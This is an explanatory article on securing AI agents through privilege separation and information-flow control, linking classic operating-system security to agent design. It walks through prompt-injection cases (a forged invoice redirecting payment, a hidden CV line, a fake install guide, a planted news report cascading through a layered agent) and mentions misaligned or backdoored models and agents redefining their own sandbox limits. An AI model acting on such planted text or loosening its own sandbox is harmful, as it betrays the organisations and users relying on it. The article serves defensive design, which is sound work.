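# Privilege separation and information-flow control in layered AI agents

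## Agents, privileges and information flow

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which are programs it uses to get information and act on the world. A coding agent edits files and runs commands; an office agent reads mail, searches records and pays bills. An agent that makes a mistake or is tricked can therefore take harmful actions. Two ideas from computer security apply to this problem. Privilege separation divides a system so that no part has both extensive rights and high exposure to attack. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and blocks any use that the rules forbid for data from that source.

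Privilege separation and information-flow control are decades older than language models, but their use in agents is recent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift between 2024 and 2026 from training models to refuse malicious text to placing a fixed policy between the model and its tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry and researchers about agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

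### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents work in much the same way. An ordinary program assembles a text from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The text is converted into a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces further tokens, which form either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the text and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model produces a final answer.

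The model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program carries out the call, using the program's own passwords and access rights. A check that does not depend on the model can therefore run between the request and its execution.

Everything the model has read during a task is in its context, the text that the program passes to it at each step. In Codex, the context keeps growing because each new prompt begins with the whole previous one, and when the user writes again, the next turn starts from the full history. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a web page from the third call can still influence the arguments of the last. When the context approaches its maximum length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may well preserve any instruction planted in the original.

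### One channel for instructions and data

Codex gives each item in the context a role, and the roles have a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A role indicates how much weight an item should have, but it works only if the model respects it, so it is not a form of access control. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to how agents combine trusted prompts with untrusted tool results. Agents put separators between the two, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token.

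Telling a model about a limit is different from enforcing it. Codex does both for its shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. A message in the context describes which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, and a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, enforces those limits. But the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

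Prompt injection exploits the shared channel by getting an agent to follow, as an instruction, text that it should only have read. In the direct form, the attacker uses the system, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text where the agent will fetch it and needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model in a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it for interview.

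Indirect injection is the more serious form for agents, because most of what they do is read other people's text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described it in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that only the user could prompt the model. They showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other services, and compared this to letting a stranger run code. Of the 37 papers on attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 direct. Besides causing unwanted actions, planted text can lead an agent that browses the web to suppress or falsify information, or to expose any sensitive material in its context, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

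Whether better models will solve the problem is disputed, and the arguments for pessimism vary in strength. David C expects that programmers may never fully cure prompt injection the way they cured SQL injection, an older attack on databases. His argument is architectural, and he presents its conclusion as likely rather than proven. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable boundary between instructions and data. In 2026 the security researcher Ariel Fogel still called the problem unsolved, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Training can make a model harder to fool, but that only makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and someone attacking a payment system can keep trying.

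### Privileges, layers and what they protect

A privilege is the right to perform an operation, such as sending a message, paying money or changing a file. NIST's glossary entry *privilege* adds that an authority defines privileges and expresses them in policy or rules. An agent gets its privileges through its tools. Whoever installs a payment tool and gives it the company's bank credentials gives the agent the privilege to pay. The program applies those credentials to whichever call the model produces, so anyone who can determine the call can in effect use the credentials. David C advises designers to rate the possible damage from an injection as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

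A layer is a part of an agent with its own task, its own rights and defined channels to the other parts. It may be a separate model, a new call to the same model with a different context, or ordinary software. An agent that does everything in one context has a single layer, so any text it reads can influence how it uses any of its privileges. Using several agents does not by itself remove this risk. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST's request, warns that an attacker can manipulate an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner one, bypassing checks that would have applied if a single agent had done the whole job. The channels between layers therefore need rules, in addition to the limits on each layer.

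Those rules and limits protect integrity and confidentiality. NIST's glossary defines *integrity* as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. For agents the term must also cover actions, so here it means protecting actions and data from untrusted influence. Li and colleagues count unwanted emails and financial transfers as integrity violations, along with less obvious failures, such as an agent buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. Confidentiality means protecting secrets from disclosure, and NIST's glossary entry *confidentiality* describes it as preserving authorised restrictions on access. Secrets are hard to contain in an agent because they spread into tool results, working files and stored memories, and a later step may send any of these out. Security engineers usually add availability, the ability of a system to keep serving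 its users, but separating privileges does little to protect it.

A system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it stop, correct or change it without resistance. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015) and set four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. They thought systems would not have these properties by default, because a system with the wrong goals can better achieve those goals if nobody corrects it.

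### An outsider's text and a misaligned model

Separation has to contain two threats, both listed in NIST's request, and a design that handles one may do nothing about the other. The first is adversarial data, with indirect prompt injection as the leading example. The second is models that no attacker has compromised but that still pursue misaligned objectives, or that satisfy the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

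Narisetty and colleagues describe what they regard as the standard threat assumptions. The attacker controls at least one source that the agent reads, knows how the system and its defences work, and can adapt to them. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the software that enforces the policy. The developer's instructions and the user's typed input are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, other agents' output, and the agent's own stored memory. The model is assumed to be honest but easily misled, and safe to rely on if it has read only trusted text.

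The weakest of these assumptions is that the user can be trusted. Narisetty and colleagues cite a warning from the developer Simon Willison that a user may paste in text from elsewhere without realising what it contains. The system will then treat a stranger's words as the user's own, and any defence that relies on the origin of data will have the wrong origin for that text.

If a model is misaligned, its output is suspect even when its input is clean. The ordinary software around the model, the tools, the credential store and the people who set the policy can still be trusted. Keeping hostile text away from the planner is a strong defence against outsiders, but it doesn't help if the planner itself has the wrong aim. Tracking the origin of data will catch an account number from a stranger's email, but not a harmful payment that the model has put together from the company's own records. Withholding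 a privilege works against both outsiders and misaligned models, provided the model cannot get it back. Fogel described prompt injection attacks in which the agent's own output had redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, and a misaligned model could do the same without an attacker.

Some cases fall between the two. If an attacker poisons a model's training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a later signal triggers, the cause is an outsider, but the resulting model shouldn't be trusted, and a designer does best to treat it as misaligned. For practical purposes, plain error belongs in the same category. Li and colleagues point out that an agent recovering from a fault may repeat an action it has already performed. If the agent pays an invoice twice this way, the company is harmed even though no one intended it.

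### An accounts assistant

Consider a company that uses an agent to deal with its incoming invoices. The assistant has four tools.

| Tool | What it adds to the context | Who can write that text | What it changes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Messages and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing |
| Read the bank balance | The current balance | The bank | Nothing |
| Look up a supplier | The name and account number on file | The company's staff | Nothing |
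| Make a payment | A confirmation | The bank | Money leaves the company |

Suppose that all four belong to a single layer. A clerk asks the assistant to pay today's invoices. The model calls the inbox tool, and the program appends the new messages to the context. One looks like an ordinary invoice from a regular supplier, but a line in it says that the supplier has changed banks and that the payment should go to a new account without the usual lookup. The clerk's request and the stranger's line are now in the same context. If the model acts on the line, it produces a payment call with the amount and account number from the email. The program executes the call because it is correctly formed and the assistant is authorized to pay. The bank receives a valid order from its own customer. Nothing in this process checks whether the account number came from someone entitled to decide where the payment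 goes.

A good model might well ignore the line or flag it to the clerk. But the company's money is safe only if the model does so every time, however the line is worded, and the attacker can send another email with almost no effort.

The email may cause a payment that nobody requested, which changes what the assistant does. It may also leave the clerk's plan unchanged and supply only a false account number. This does not require any instruction in the email, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would find nothing. Human clerks fall for forged invoices of this kind too. A payment can also leak secrets, because it usually carries a reference that the recipient can read, and a misled model could write the bank balance into it. Security engineers call a point where data takes effect or leaves the system a sink. The arguments of the payment tool are a sink for both integrity and confidentiality.

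A misaligned model can cause harm without receiving an email from an attacker. An assistant told to keep the list of overdue invoices short could pay the ones that the company disputes, even if every message in its context is genuine and every account number matches the supplier's file.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who writes to the company has no right to spend its money, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email should no longer be able to make payments. But this assistant's job is to pay invoices that arrive by email. If the layer that reads the email must not hold the payment tool, another layer has to hold it, and that layer needs at least an amount and a supplier's name, both of which come from the email. The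 designer therefore has to decide which part of the assistant may act and what information may flow to it.

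## Precedents in operating-system and software security

Designers of shared computers faced both decisions in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine, many of them writing their own programs, and no system on the market could safely keep these users apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought a safe system would need.

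### The reference monitor

Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away. An organisation cleared everyone who used the machine to the level of its most secret file, locked the room and protected the communication lines. Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could attack from inside by writing programs. Existing systems had internal controls, but their designers had meant them to contain accidents. An agent that reads a stranger's email faces much the same threat, because the hostile text arrives through a normal channel and the agent is meant to process it.

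The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program or its user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In a matrix for the accounts assistant, a layer that handles mail would have "read" under the inbox and nothing under the payment tool.

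Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must always invoke it, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

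He then measured a real system against them, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple kind of reference monitor. For input and output, though, the program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran with that check suspended. GCOS III could not be relied on to do the checking itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse fully, and several teams of test attackers had already broken into it.

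A language model misses the size requirement by a much wider margin, since no one can audit its billions of parameters as they would a program. A second model that reviews the first one's actions may be a useful extra safeguard, but it isn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. A reference monitor fits most naturally in the software that receives the model's tool calls, and Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's requirements as a checklist for defences there. They note that a policy written by a language model is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people can verify the mechanism. Codex's sandbox confines only the built-in shell tool, so the agent's other tools need their own monitors.

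The panel did think existing machines could support secure systems of a narrow kind. If users could only send queries to a database, and the query program checked each one, the hardware of 1972 was good enough, provided nobody had planted a trap door (a hidden way past the controls) in the software underneath. Designers failed when users could write their own programs. A similar distinction applies to agents. The accounts assistant has four tools that take a few arguments each, and a monitor can check those. An agent with a shell can write and run almost any program, so checking the wording of its commands achieves little, and the operating system has to confine what they do.

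The reference monitor also depends on reliable identification of every user, working hardware, and protection for the building and the communication lines, none of which it provides. For an agent, identification has to include knowing who wrote each piece of text in the context, which is harder than checking a password. Anderson also did not think that testing could replace analysis. "Tiger teams", friendly experts who tried to break into systems, had so far succeeded every time, and he pointed out that a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown.

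### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for builders who had no method of excluding all flaws. They meant the principles as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

The best-known precedent is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to investigate after somebody misuses a privilege.

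Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because it makes mistakes easier to detect. Users soon complain if a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, whereas a failure to forbid something harmful goes unnoticed in normal use. For the accounts assistant, this favours a list of suppliers it may pay over a list of accounts it may not.

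Complete mediation means checking every access, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, designers should also be suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A user who clicks "always allow" creates such a remembered result before the agent has read whatever it will read next. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because unwanted access paths do not show up in ordinary use and somebody has to find them by inspecting the code line by line.

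Saltzer and Schroeder used "separation of privilege" in a narrower sense than engineers now use "privilege separation". They meant a lock with two keys held by different people, as on a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A payment that needs both the assistant's call and a clerk's approval follows this principle only if the approval is independent. A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary of the invoice adds very little protection.

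The other three principles also apply to agents. Least common mechanism means treating anything users share as a possible channel for information between them, such as a memory store that an agent keeps across users. Open design means that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the mechanism, which fits the now standard assumption that attackers know the defence. Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely, a requirement that an approval box appearing fifty times a day does not meet.

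It is harder to determine what a user can access when permissions can change. Saltzer and Schroeder considered how to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the permissions on the file, or change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent that can edit its own configuration file effectively holds every privilege that the file can grant.

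Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor depends heavily on both simplicity and complete mediation.

### Why secrecy and integrity need separate labels

An access check determines whether a program may open a file, but does not control what the program does with the contents afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described control over that later use as "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems of the time could enforce such a restriction, and none did so completely. The military had long done something similar with paper documents, which keep their "Top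 Secret" stamp no matter who holds them.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the military practice into rules for computers during the 1970s. Every user or program has a clearance and every file has a classification. A program may not read a file above its own level ("no read up") or write to one below it ("no write down"). The ban on writing down is needed because even an officer who has promised to keep secrets may run an untrustworthy program, which could otherwise copy a secret file into one that anybody can read. The rules also need restrictions on changing levels, because a system that relabeled everything as unclassified on request would obey both rules without keeping anything secret.

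These rules do not stop a low-level user from corrupting a high-level file, because they permit writing up. Kenneth Biba addressed that problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). In the strict version of his model, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to anything of higher integrity. In a more lenient version, called the low-water mark, the program may read lower-integrity data, but its own integrity level then drops to match. Narisetty and colleagues apply the lenient version to agents. A model that has read untrusted text drops to a lower integrity level and can no longer authorise an action that requires high integrity. Both the drop and the ban on writing up are necessary, because the drop only records the contamination, while the ban blocks the action.

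An example company with only two levels shows how much the two models differ. The payment layer, the ledger and the bank balance are high, while strangers' emails, outgoing mail and the layer that handles both are low.

| Operation | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba, strict) |
|---|---|---|
| The payment layer reads a stranger's email | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The payment layer writes to outgoing mail | Forbidden | Allowed |
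| The mail layer reads the bank balance | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The mail layer writes to the ledger | Allowed | Forbidden |

The secrecy and integrity models permit opposite flows of data. When the payment layer reads a stranger's email, no secret escapes, but the email may mislead the layer. When it writes to outgoing mail, nothing corrupts the ledger, but the bank balance may leak. If a designer applied both models to a single set of levels, nothing could pass between high and low in either direction, and the assistant would be useless. Each piece of data therefore needs separate labels for secrecy and trust. The bank balance is secret and trusted, a job applicant's CV is secret but untrusted, and the company's published address is trusted but not secret.

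A single ranking of secrecy levels is also too simple for most organisations. If two competing suppliers each quote prices in confidence, neither set of prices is more secret than the other, but each must be kept from different people. In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs of labels can't be ranked against each other, but every pair has a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both. A comparison of the two suppliers' prices would get the lowest label above both, so only someone entitled to see both sets could read it.

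### How OpenSSH separates privileges

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server once handled each connection in a process that kept superuser rights, which give control of the whole machine, until the connection ended. The process needed those rights to check passwords, sign messages with the machine's secret key and open terminals for users. But it also interpreted data from people who had not logged in, so one programming error could give them control of the machine.

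Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split this process in two. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and its file system access is limited to an empty directory in which it cannot create files. A privileged process called the monitor has no contact with the network and performs the few operations that need special rights, on request from the unprivileged process.

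Before login, those requests follow a fixed order:

1. The unprivileged process asks for the mathematical parameters of the key exchange, and for a signature that proves the server's identity to the visitor.
2. Once the key exchange is complete, it may ask only whether a given user name is valid and may log in.
3. It may then submit a password or some other proof, which the monitor checks for itself.

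If a request arrives that the current stage does not permit, the monitor shuts down.

Much of the protection comes from how the requests are designed. The unprivileged process submits a digest of the exchanged values and the monitor returns a signature, so the process never receives the secret key. The process also cannot declare that a user has logged in, because the monitor determines that with its own check. An attacker who fully controls the unprivileged process can do little more with the monitor than submit a password for testing.

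After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process with only that user's rights. The old process hands over its working state before it exits, and the new process unpacks that state itself so that corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. If the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes along access to it only.

Provos and colleagues found that, including outside libraries, 8,391 lines of code (32.3%) still ran with special privilege and 17,589 (67.7%) ran without it. In OpenSSH's own code, the privileged share was about a quarter. They estimated that two-thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. They acknowledged that this estimate was rough, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code.

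Actual bugs are stronger evidence. Privilege separation would have contained the earlier flaws that were examined, including one in the zlib compression library that an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found. It also contained flaws discovered after the new design was built, including one that would otherwise have let an attacker gain superuser rights without logging in.

Privilege separation in OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. With compression on, a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and a 10-megabyte transfer took 4.243 seconds instead of 4.229, differences smaller than the variation between runs. An attacker who controls the unprivileged process can still try to exhaust the machine's resources, connect to other computers on the local network, or find a bug in the monitor by sending it malformed requests.

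The monitor doesn't need to trust the other process because it has the information needed to check each request. For example, it compares a password with its own records. The payment layer of an accounts assistant could likewise check an account number against the supplier file. The amount is harder to check because, unless the company keeps a record of what it ordered, the only source for it is the email.

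### Browser sandboxes and systems that track flow

Web browsers brought the same division to personal computers. In Chrome, sandboxed processes interpret web pages and run their scripts, while a separate process with more privileges handles files and other resources on the user's behalf. A malicious page that exploits a bug in the page-rendering code must still escape the sandbox before it can access the user's documents.

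*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) cites a design rule from browser security called the Rule of 2, which allows a component to have at most two of untrusted input, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. An unsafe implementation typically means code in a language such as C++, where a bug can let input overwrite the program's memory. Browser developers can sometimes fix this by rewriting the component in a safer language, but nobody knows how to build a language model that reliably resists hostile text. If every model counts as an unsafe implementation, a layer that reads untrusted text cannot have high privilege under the rule. Most agents break the rule because, as Kim and colleagues observe, they run by default as a single unit with full access to every tool and all data.

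A sandbox limits what a component can reach, but does not restrict where information goes once the component has legitimately received it and has a way to send it on. Some operating systems have tried to control this flow as well. ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications.

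Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented HiStar, a research operating system, in 2006. Its kernel attaches labels to running programs, stored data and devices, and checks the flow of information between them. A virus scanner, for example, has to read all of a user's files, so file permissions cannot prevent it from sending them to an outsider. Under HiStar, the scanner can read private files only while it carries a label that bars it from the network, so the user can run it without trusting its code.

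Labels of this kind tend to accumulate. Under ADEPT's rule, a long report that draws on one secret file becomes secret as a whole. To keep the system usable, someone must have the right to lower labels, and anyone with that right can release a secret by mistake.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

Databases once had a version of the problem that agents have now. Suppose a website looks up suppliers by inserting whatever name a visitor types into a database command. If the visitor's text includes characters that end the name and start a new command, the database runs that command too. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases. In 2025, David C wrote that it was nearly 30 years old.

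Parameterised queries remove the flaw. The program first sends the command with a gap where the name belongs. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure, and only then receives the visitor's text as a value for the gap. The text therefore can't become a command, whatever it contains. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

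Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, where input overwrites memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, where a web page runs text supplied by an attacker. They argue that changing the structure of the system worked against the older attacks, whereas trying to recognise malicious input did not.

The structural fix for SQL injection depends on SQL's formal grammar, which determines where a command ends and a value begins. Natural language has no such boundary. The words "Please use our new account" could be an instruction, a quotation or part of a complaint. A model also reads everything as one sequence, so there is no point at which it has finished processing instructions and treats the rest only as data.

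Tool calls do have a grammar, so the surrounding program can parse a payment call and treat the account field purely as a value. Text in that field then cannot turn the payment into some other operation. This protects the form of the call but does not affect the model's decision to make it.

Preventing injection entirely would not solve the problem of false data. A parameterised query will still store a forged account number. Kim and colleagues compare such cases with data-only attacks on ordinary software, in which an attacker changes what a program does without adding any code. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent fetches a guide from a fake repository and runs the malicious command it contains. The agent has done what the user asked, so even perfectly separating the user's instructions from other text would not settle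 whether it should trust this guide.

### What carries over to agents

Least privilege, refusal by default and a check outside the model all carry over to agents. They are in one respect easier to apply there, because an agent normally affects the world through tool calls, which already provide a place to check its actions. Anderson warned that security added to a finished system has little chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues nevertheless consider retrofitting largely solved for agents, at least in prototype, because some monitors work at the tool boundary and leave the agent unchanged. This applies to checks on actions, however, and in their comparison the designs that divide the agent itself generally require developers to rebuild it.

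Isolation between processes carries over less well to layered agents. An operating system can stop one process from writing into another's memory, but the layers of an agent have to exchange information, and a model may obey text that it receives. OpenSSH's monitor reads a request number and a few fields, and the wording of those fields cannot make it do something else. If the payment layer is a model that reads free text from the mail layer, running the two on separate machines will not stop an attacker's instructions from reaching it. Anderson noticed a similar weakness in early networks, where each computer accepted messages from the others on the questionable assumption that they were secure, so an attacker who controlled one could compromise them all.

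OpenSSH also had the advantage of a fixed protocol. Every login follows nearly the same steps, so programmers could write the table of permitted requests once. An agent may get a different task every hour, so someone or something has to decide each time which actions the task requires. The privileged part of OpenSSH is also conventional code that people can audit. If the privileged part of an agent is a model, auditing the surrounding code cannot rule out that the model is misaligned, so the model needs its own monitor made of ordinary software.

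Process separation spread widely, while flow control remained largely confined to military and research systems. According to the notes supplied with OpenSSH, process separation was at one stage enabled by default and later became mandatory. Other network programs, including the mail system Postfix, had already adopted similar divisions, and Kilpatrick's *Privman* (2003) offered a library to help programmers split their own software.

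The effort each approach requires probably explains much of the difference. Separation in OpenSSH used facilities that Unix systems already had and changed about 2% of the existing code, with no effect that users would notice. Flow control requires labels on all data, programs that keep working as labels accumulate, and people with the time and authority to approve exceptions. HiStar needed a new operating system. Separation also helps as soon as one program adopts it, whereas a label stops protecting data once the data passes through software that ignores the label.

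Information flow is harder to trace in an agent than in conventional software, where the code determines which inputs affect an output and a tool can follow the connection. In a language model, as Kim and colleagues point out, every input may influence every output to some extent. Measuring that influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide. A cautious system therefore has to treat every output as affected by everything in the model's context, so labels accumulate even faster than they did in ADEPT. But an agent has far fewer sinks than an operating system. The accounts assistant can send data out or cause an effect only through a handful of tool arguments, and checking labels at those points is a much smaller task than rebuilding an operating system around them.

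## Deciding which layer may touch the outside world

One way to divide an agent is to let only one layer act on the outside world and limit the others to reasoning. Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed such a design, called ACE, in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*. ACE stacks six layers in order of authority, and they write that only the lowest "interfaces with the external world for tangible behaviors".

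The Aspirational Layer, at the top, holds a written constitution containing both general moral principles and a mission for the particular agent. Global Strategy adapts the mission to the agent's circumstances. Agent Model tracks what the agent can do and what has happened to it. Executive Function writes a project plan, Cognitive Control picks the next task from it, and Task Prosecution carries out that task, for instance by sending an email or moving a robot's arm. Control flows down the stack and information flows up, which Shapiro and colleagues say makes the agent easier to correct.

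Shapiro and colleagues presented ACE as a proposal and acknowledged that no full implementation existed at the time. Their two worked examples, a computer game character and a household robot called Jeeves, are imaginary, and they left simulated attacks and formal proofs for later. But they specified the inputs and outputs of each layer, so it is possible to check how isolated the upper layers are.

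### What each layer of ACE reads and writes

| Layer | Reads | Writes | Direct contact with the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | The other layers' activity, through Global Strategy | Missions and moral judgements, to Global Strategy | None |
| Global Strategy | Missions from above; news feeds and telemetry (automatic status data) | A strategy, to Agent Model | Reads |
| Agent Model | Strategy from above; the agent's own state and memories; reference documents | A mission fitted to the agent's abilities, to Executive Function | Reads |
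| Executive Function | Missions, context and capabilities from the three layers above | A project plan, to Cognitive Control | None |
| Cognitive Control | The project plan; live telemetry from the environment and the agent | One task at a time, to Task Prosecution; results, to Executive Function | Reads |
| Task Prosecution | Single tasks, with definitions of success and failure | Actions in the environment; results, to Cognitive Control | Reads and acts |

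Only the Task Prosecution layer may act on the outside world, so a designer has one place to put a reference monitor. But four of the six layers take in information from outside.

The specification also contradicts itself. Shapiro and colleagues state that the output of Task Prosecution goes only to the environment, yet they also have it report success or failure to Cognitive Control. They say in one passage that the Aspirational Layer sends its output only to Global Strategy, and in another that it can directly control any layer. An engineer who followed the stricter wording would cut off feedback that the agent needs, while one who followed the looser wording would build channels that are not on any list of permitted flows.

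Reading can also send information out. In the robot example, Global Strategy notices a broken appliance and researches repairs that the family can afford. If it searches the web, a badly chosen query could reveal the family's budget or the days when nobody is home. A designer should therefore treat receiving data, requesting data and changing something outside as separate rights. A layer that only receives a feed can't leak a secret through it. If the layer chooses which address to request, that choice can leak a secret, so the request is a confidentiality sink even if the tool is described as "read-only".

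### How outside text can reach the top

The Aspirational Layer needs the highest integrity in the stack because every other layer relies on its judgements. Biba's strict rule would therefore forbid it from observing the layers below, which ACE allows. Under his low-water-mark policy, Global Strategy drops to low integrity when it reads a news article, and the Aspirational Layer drops when it reads from Global Strategy. Every mission it then sends down is also low-integrity, so one article lowers the integrity of the whole stack.

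Suppose someone plants a false report that a common type of boiler is leaking poisonous gas. Global Strategy picks up the report from its news feed, recognises the boiler as the one in Jeeves's house and reports the danger to the Aspirational Layer. That layer, which must reduce suffering under its constitution, orders the heating to be turned off. The order passes down through the layers until Task Prosecution turns off the boiler in midwinter, even though no layer has exceeded its authority or used a forbidden channel.

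In ACE, lower layers pass up only significant information, but this filter tests for relevance, so a false report of an emergency passes it easily. Shapiro and colleagues argue that their ordering of privileges prevents the "hijacking" in which a person's fight-or-flight response overrides their judgement. The ordering does stop a lower layer from commanding a higher one, but the lower layer can still control the information the higher one relies on. They also envisage feedback from below guiding changes to the agent's ethical frameworks, so misleading feedback could affect the principles as well as their application. They recommend having several models make the top layer's judgements together, which could correct for one model's quirks but helps much less if all the models receive the same false report.

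A designer could cut off the feeds to the upper layers, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful. Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a medical agent whose Global Strategy should shift its priorities during a pandemic, which it can hardly do without news. The alternative is to vet what comes in. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a security architecture whose input layer inspects messages, web pages, retrieved documents and tool results before they enter the agent's context. This layer can tag a text with its source, restrict its use, quarantine it or rewrite the suspicious parts. Later layers check again instead of relying on the first decision.

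The source tag is the most dependable of these measures, because ordinary software can attach it without understanding the text. Detecting a malicious passage takes judgement, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. Rewriting can remove an embedded command, but the boiler report contains no command, so it would probably survive in a shorter form.

ACE has another weakness in its bottom layer, Task Prosecution. In the robot example, this layer phones and emails repair firms, negotiates terms and tracks payments, so the layer that holds all the tools also receives input from strangers. If a language model does this work, it breaks the browser developers' Rule of 2. Shapiro and colleagues mostly use "privilege" to mean authority over other layers, and ordering the layers by authority doesn't separate the rights that matter to an attacker. Anyone building on ACE would do well to split Task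 Prosecution into several layers with different tools.

### Enforcing the boundary

The rights assigned to a layer have no effect until something outside the model enforces them. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run commands with the same permissions as the user. A layer with a shell can therefore do anything its user can, even if its prompt forbids it.

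NVIDIA's AI Red Team, whose advice the guidance presents, considers three controls mandatory:

- The sandbox blocks network connections to arbitrary sites, so that the agent cannot easily send data out or give an attacker remote control.
- It blocks writes to files outside the agent's workspace, which prevents several ways of escaping or of leaving something behind for later.
- It blocks writes to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace, because these files often control programs that run outside the sandbox.

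The last control deals with users who can change their own permissions, the problem that Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with O'Hara.

Isolation comes in several strengths. Codex uses the sandboxing features of the user's operating system, which restrict each command but leave it running in the user's normal environment. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for this reason but does not treat it as mandatory.

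OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the compromises in the sandbox's default settings. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only to the workspace, except for protected folders that hold its own configuration and the project's version history. It can read most other files on the machine because compilers and build tools need them, and some of those files may contain passwords. The network ban compensates for this broad read access, so a user who turns the network on to download a software library weakens the protection of every readable secret.

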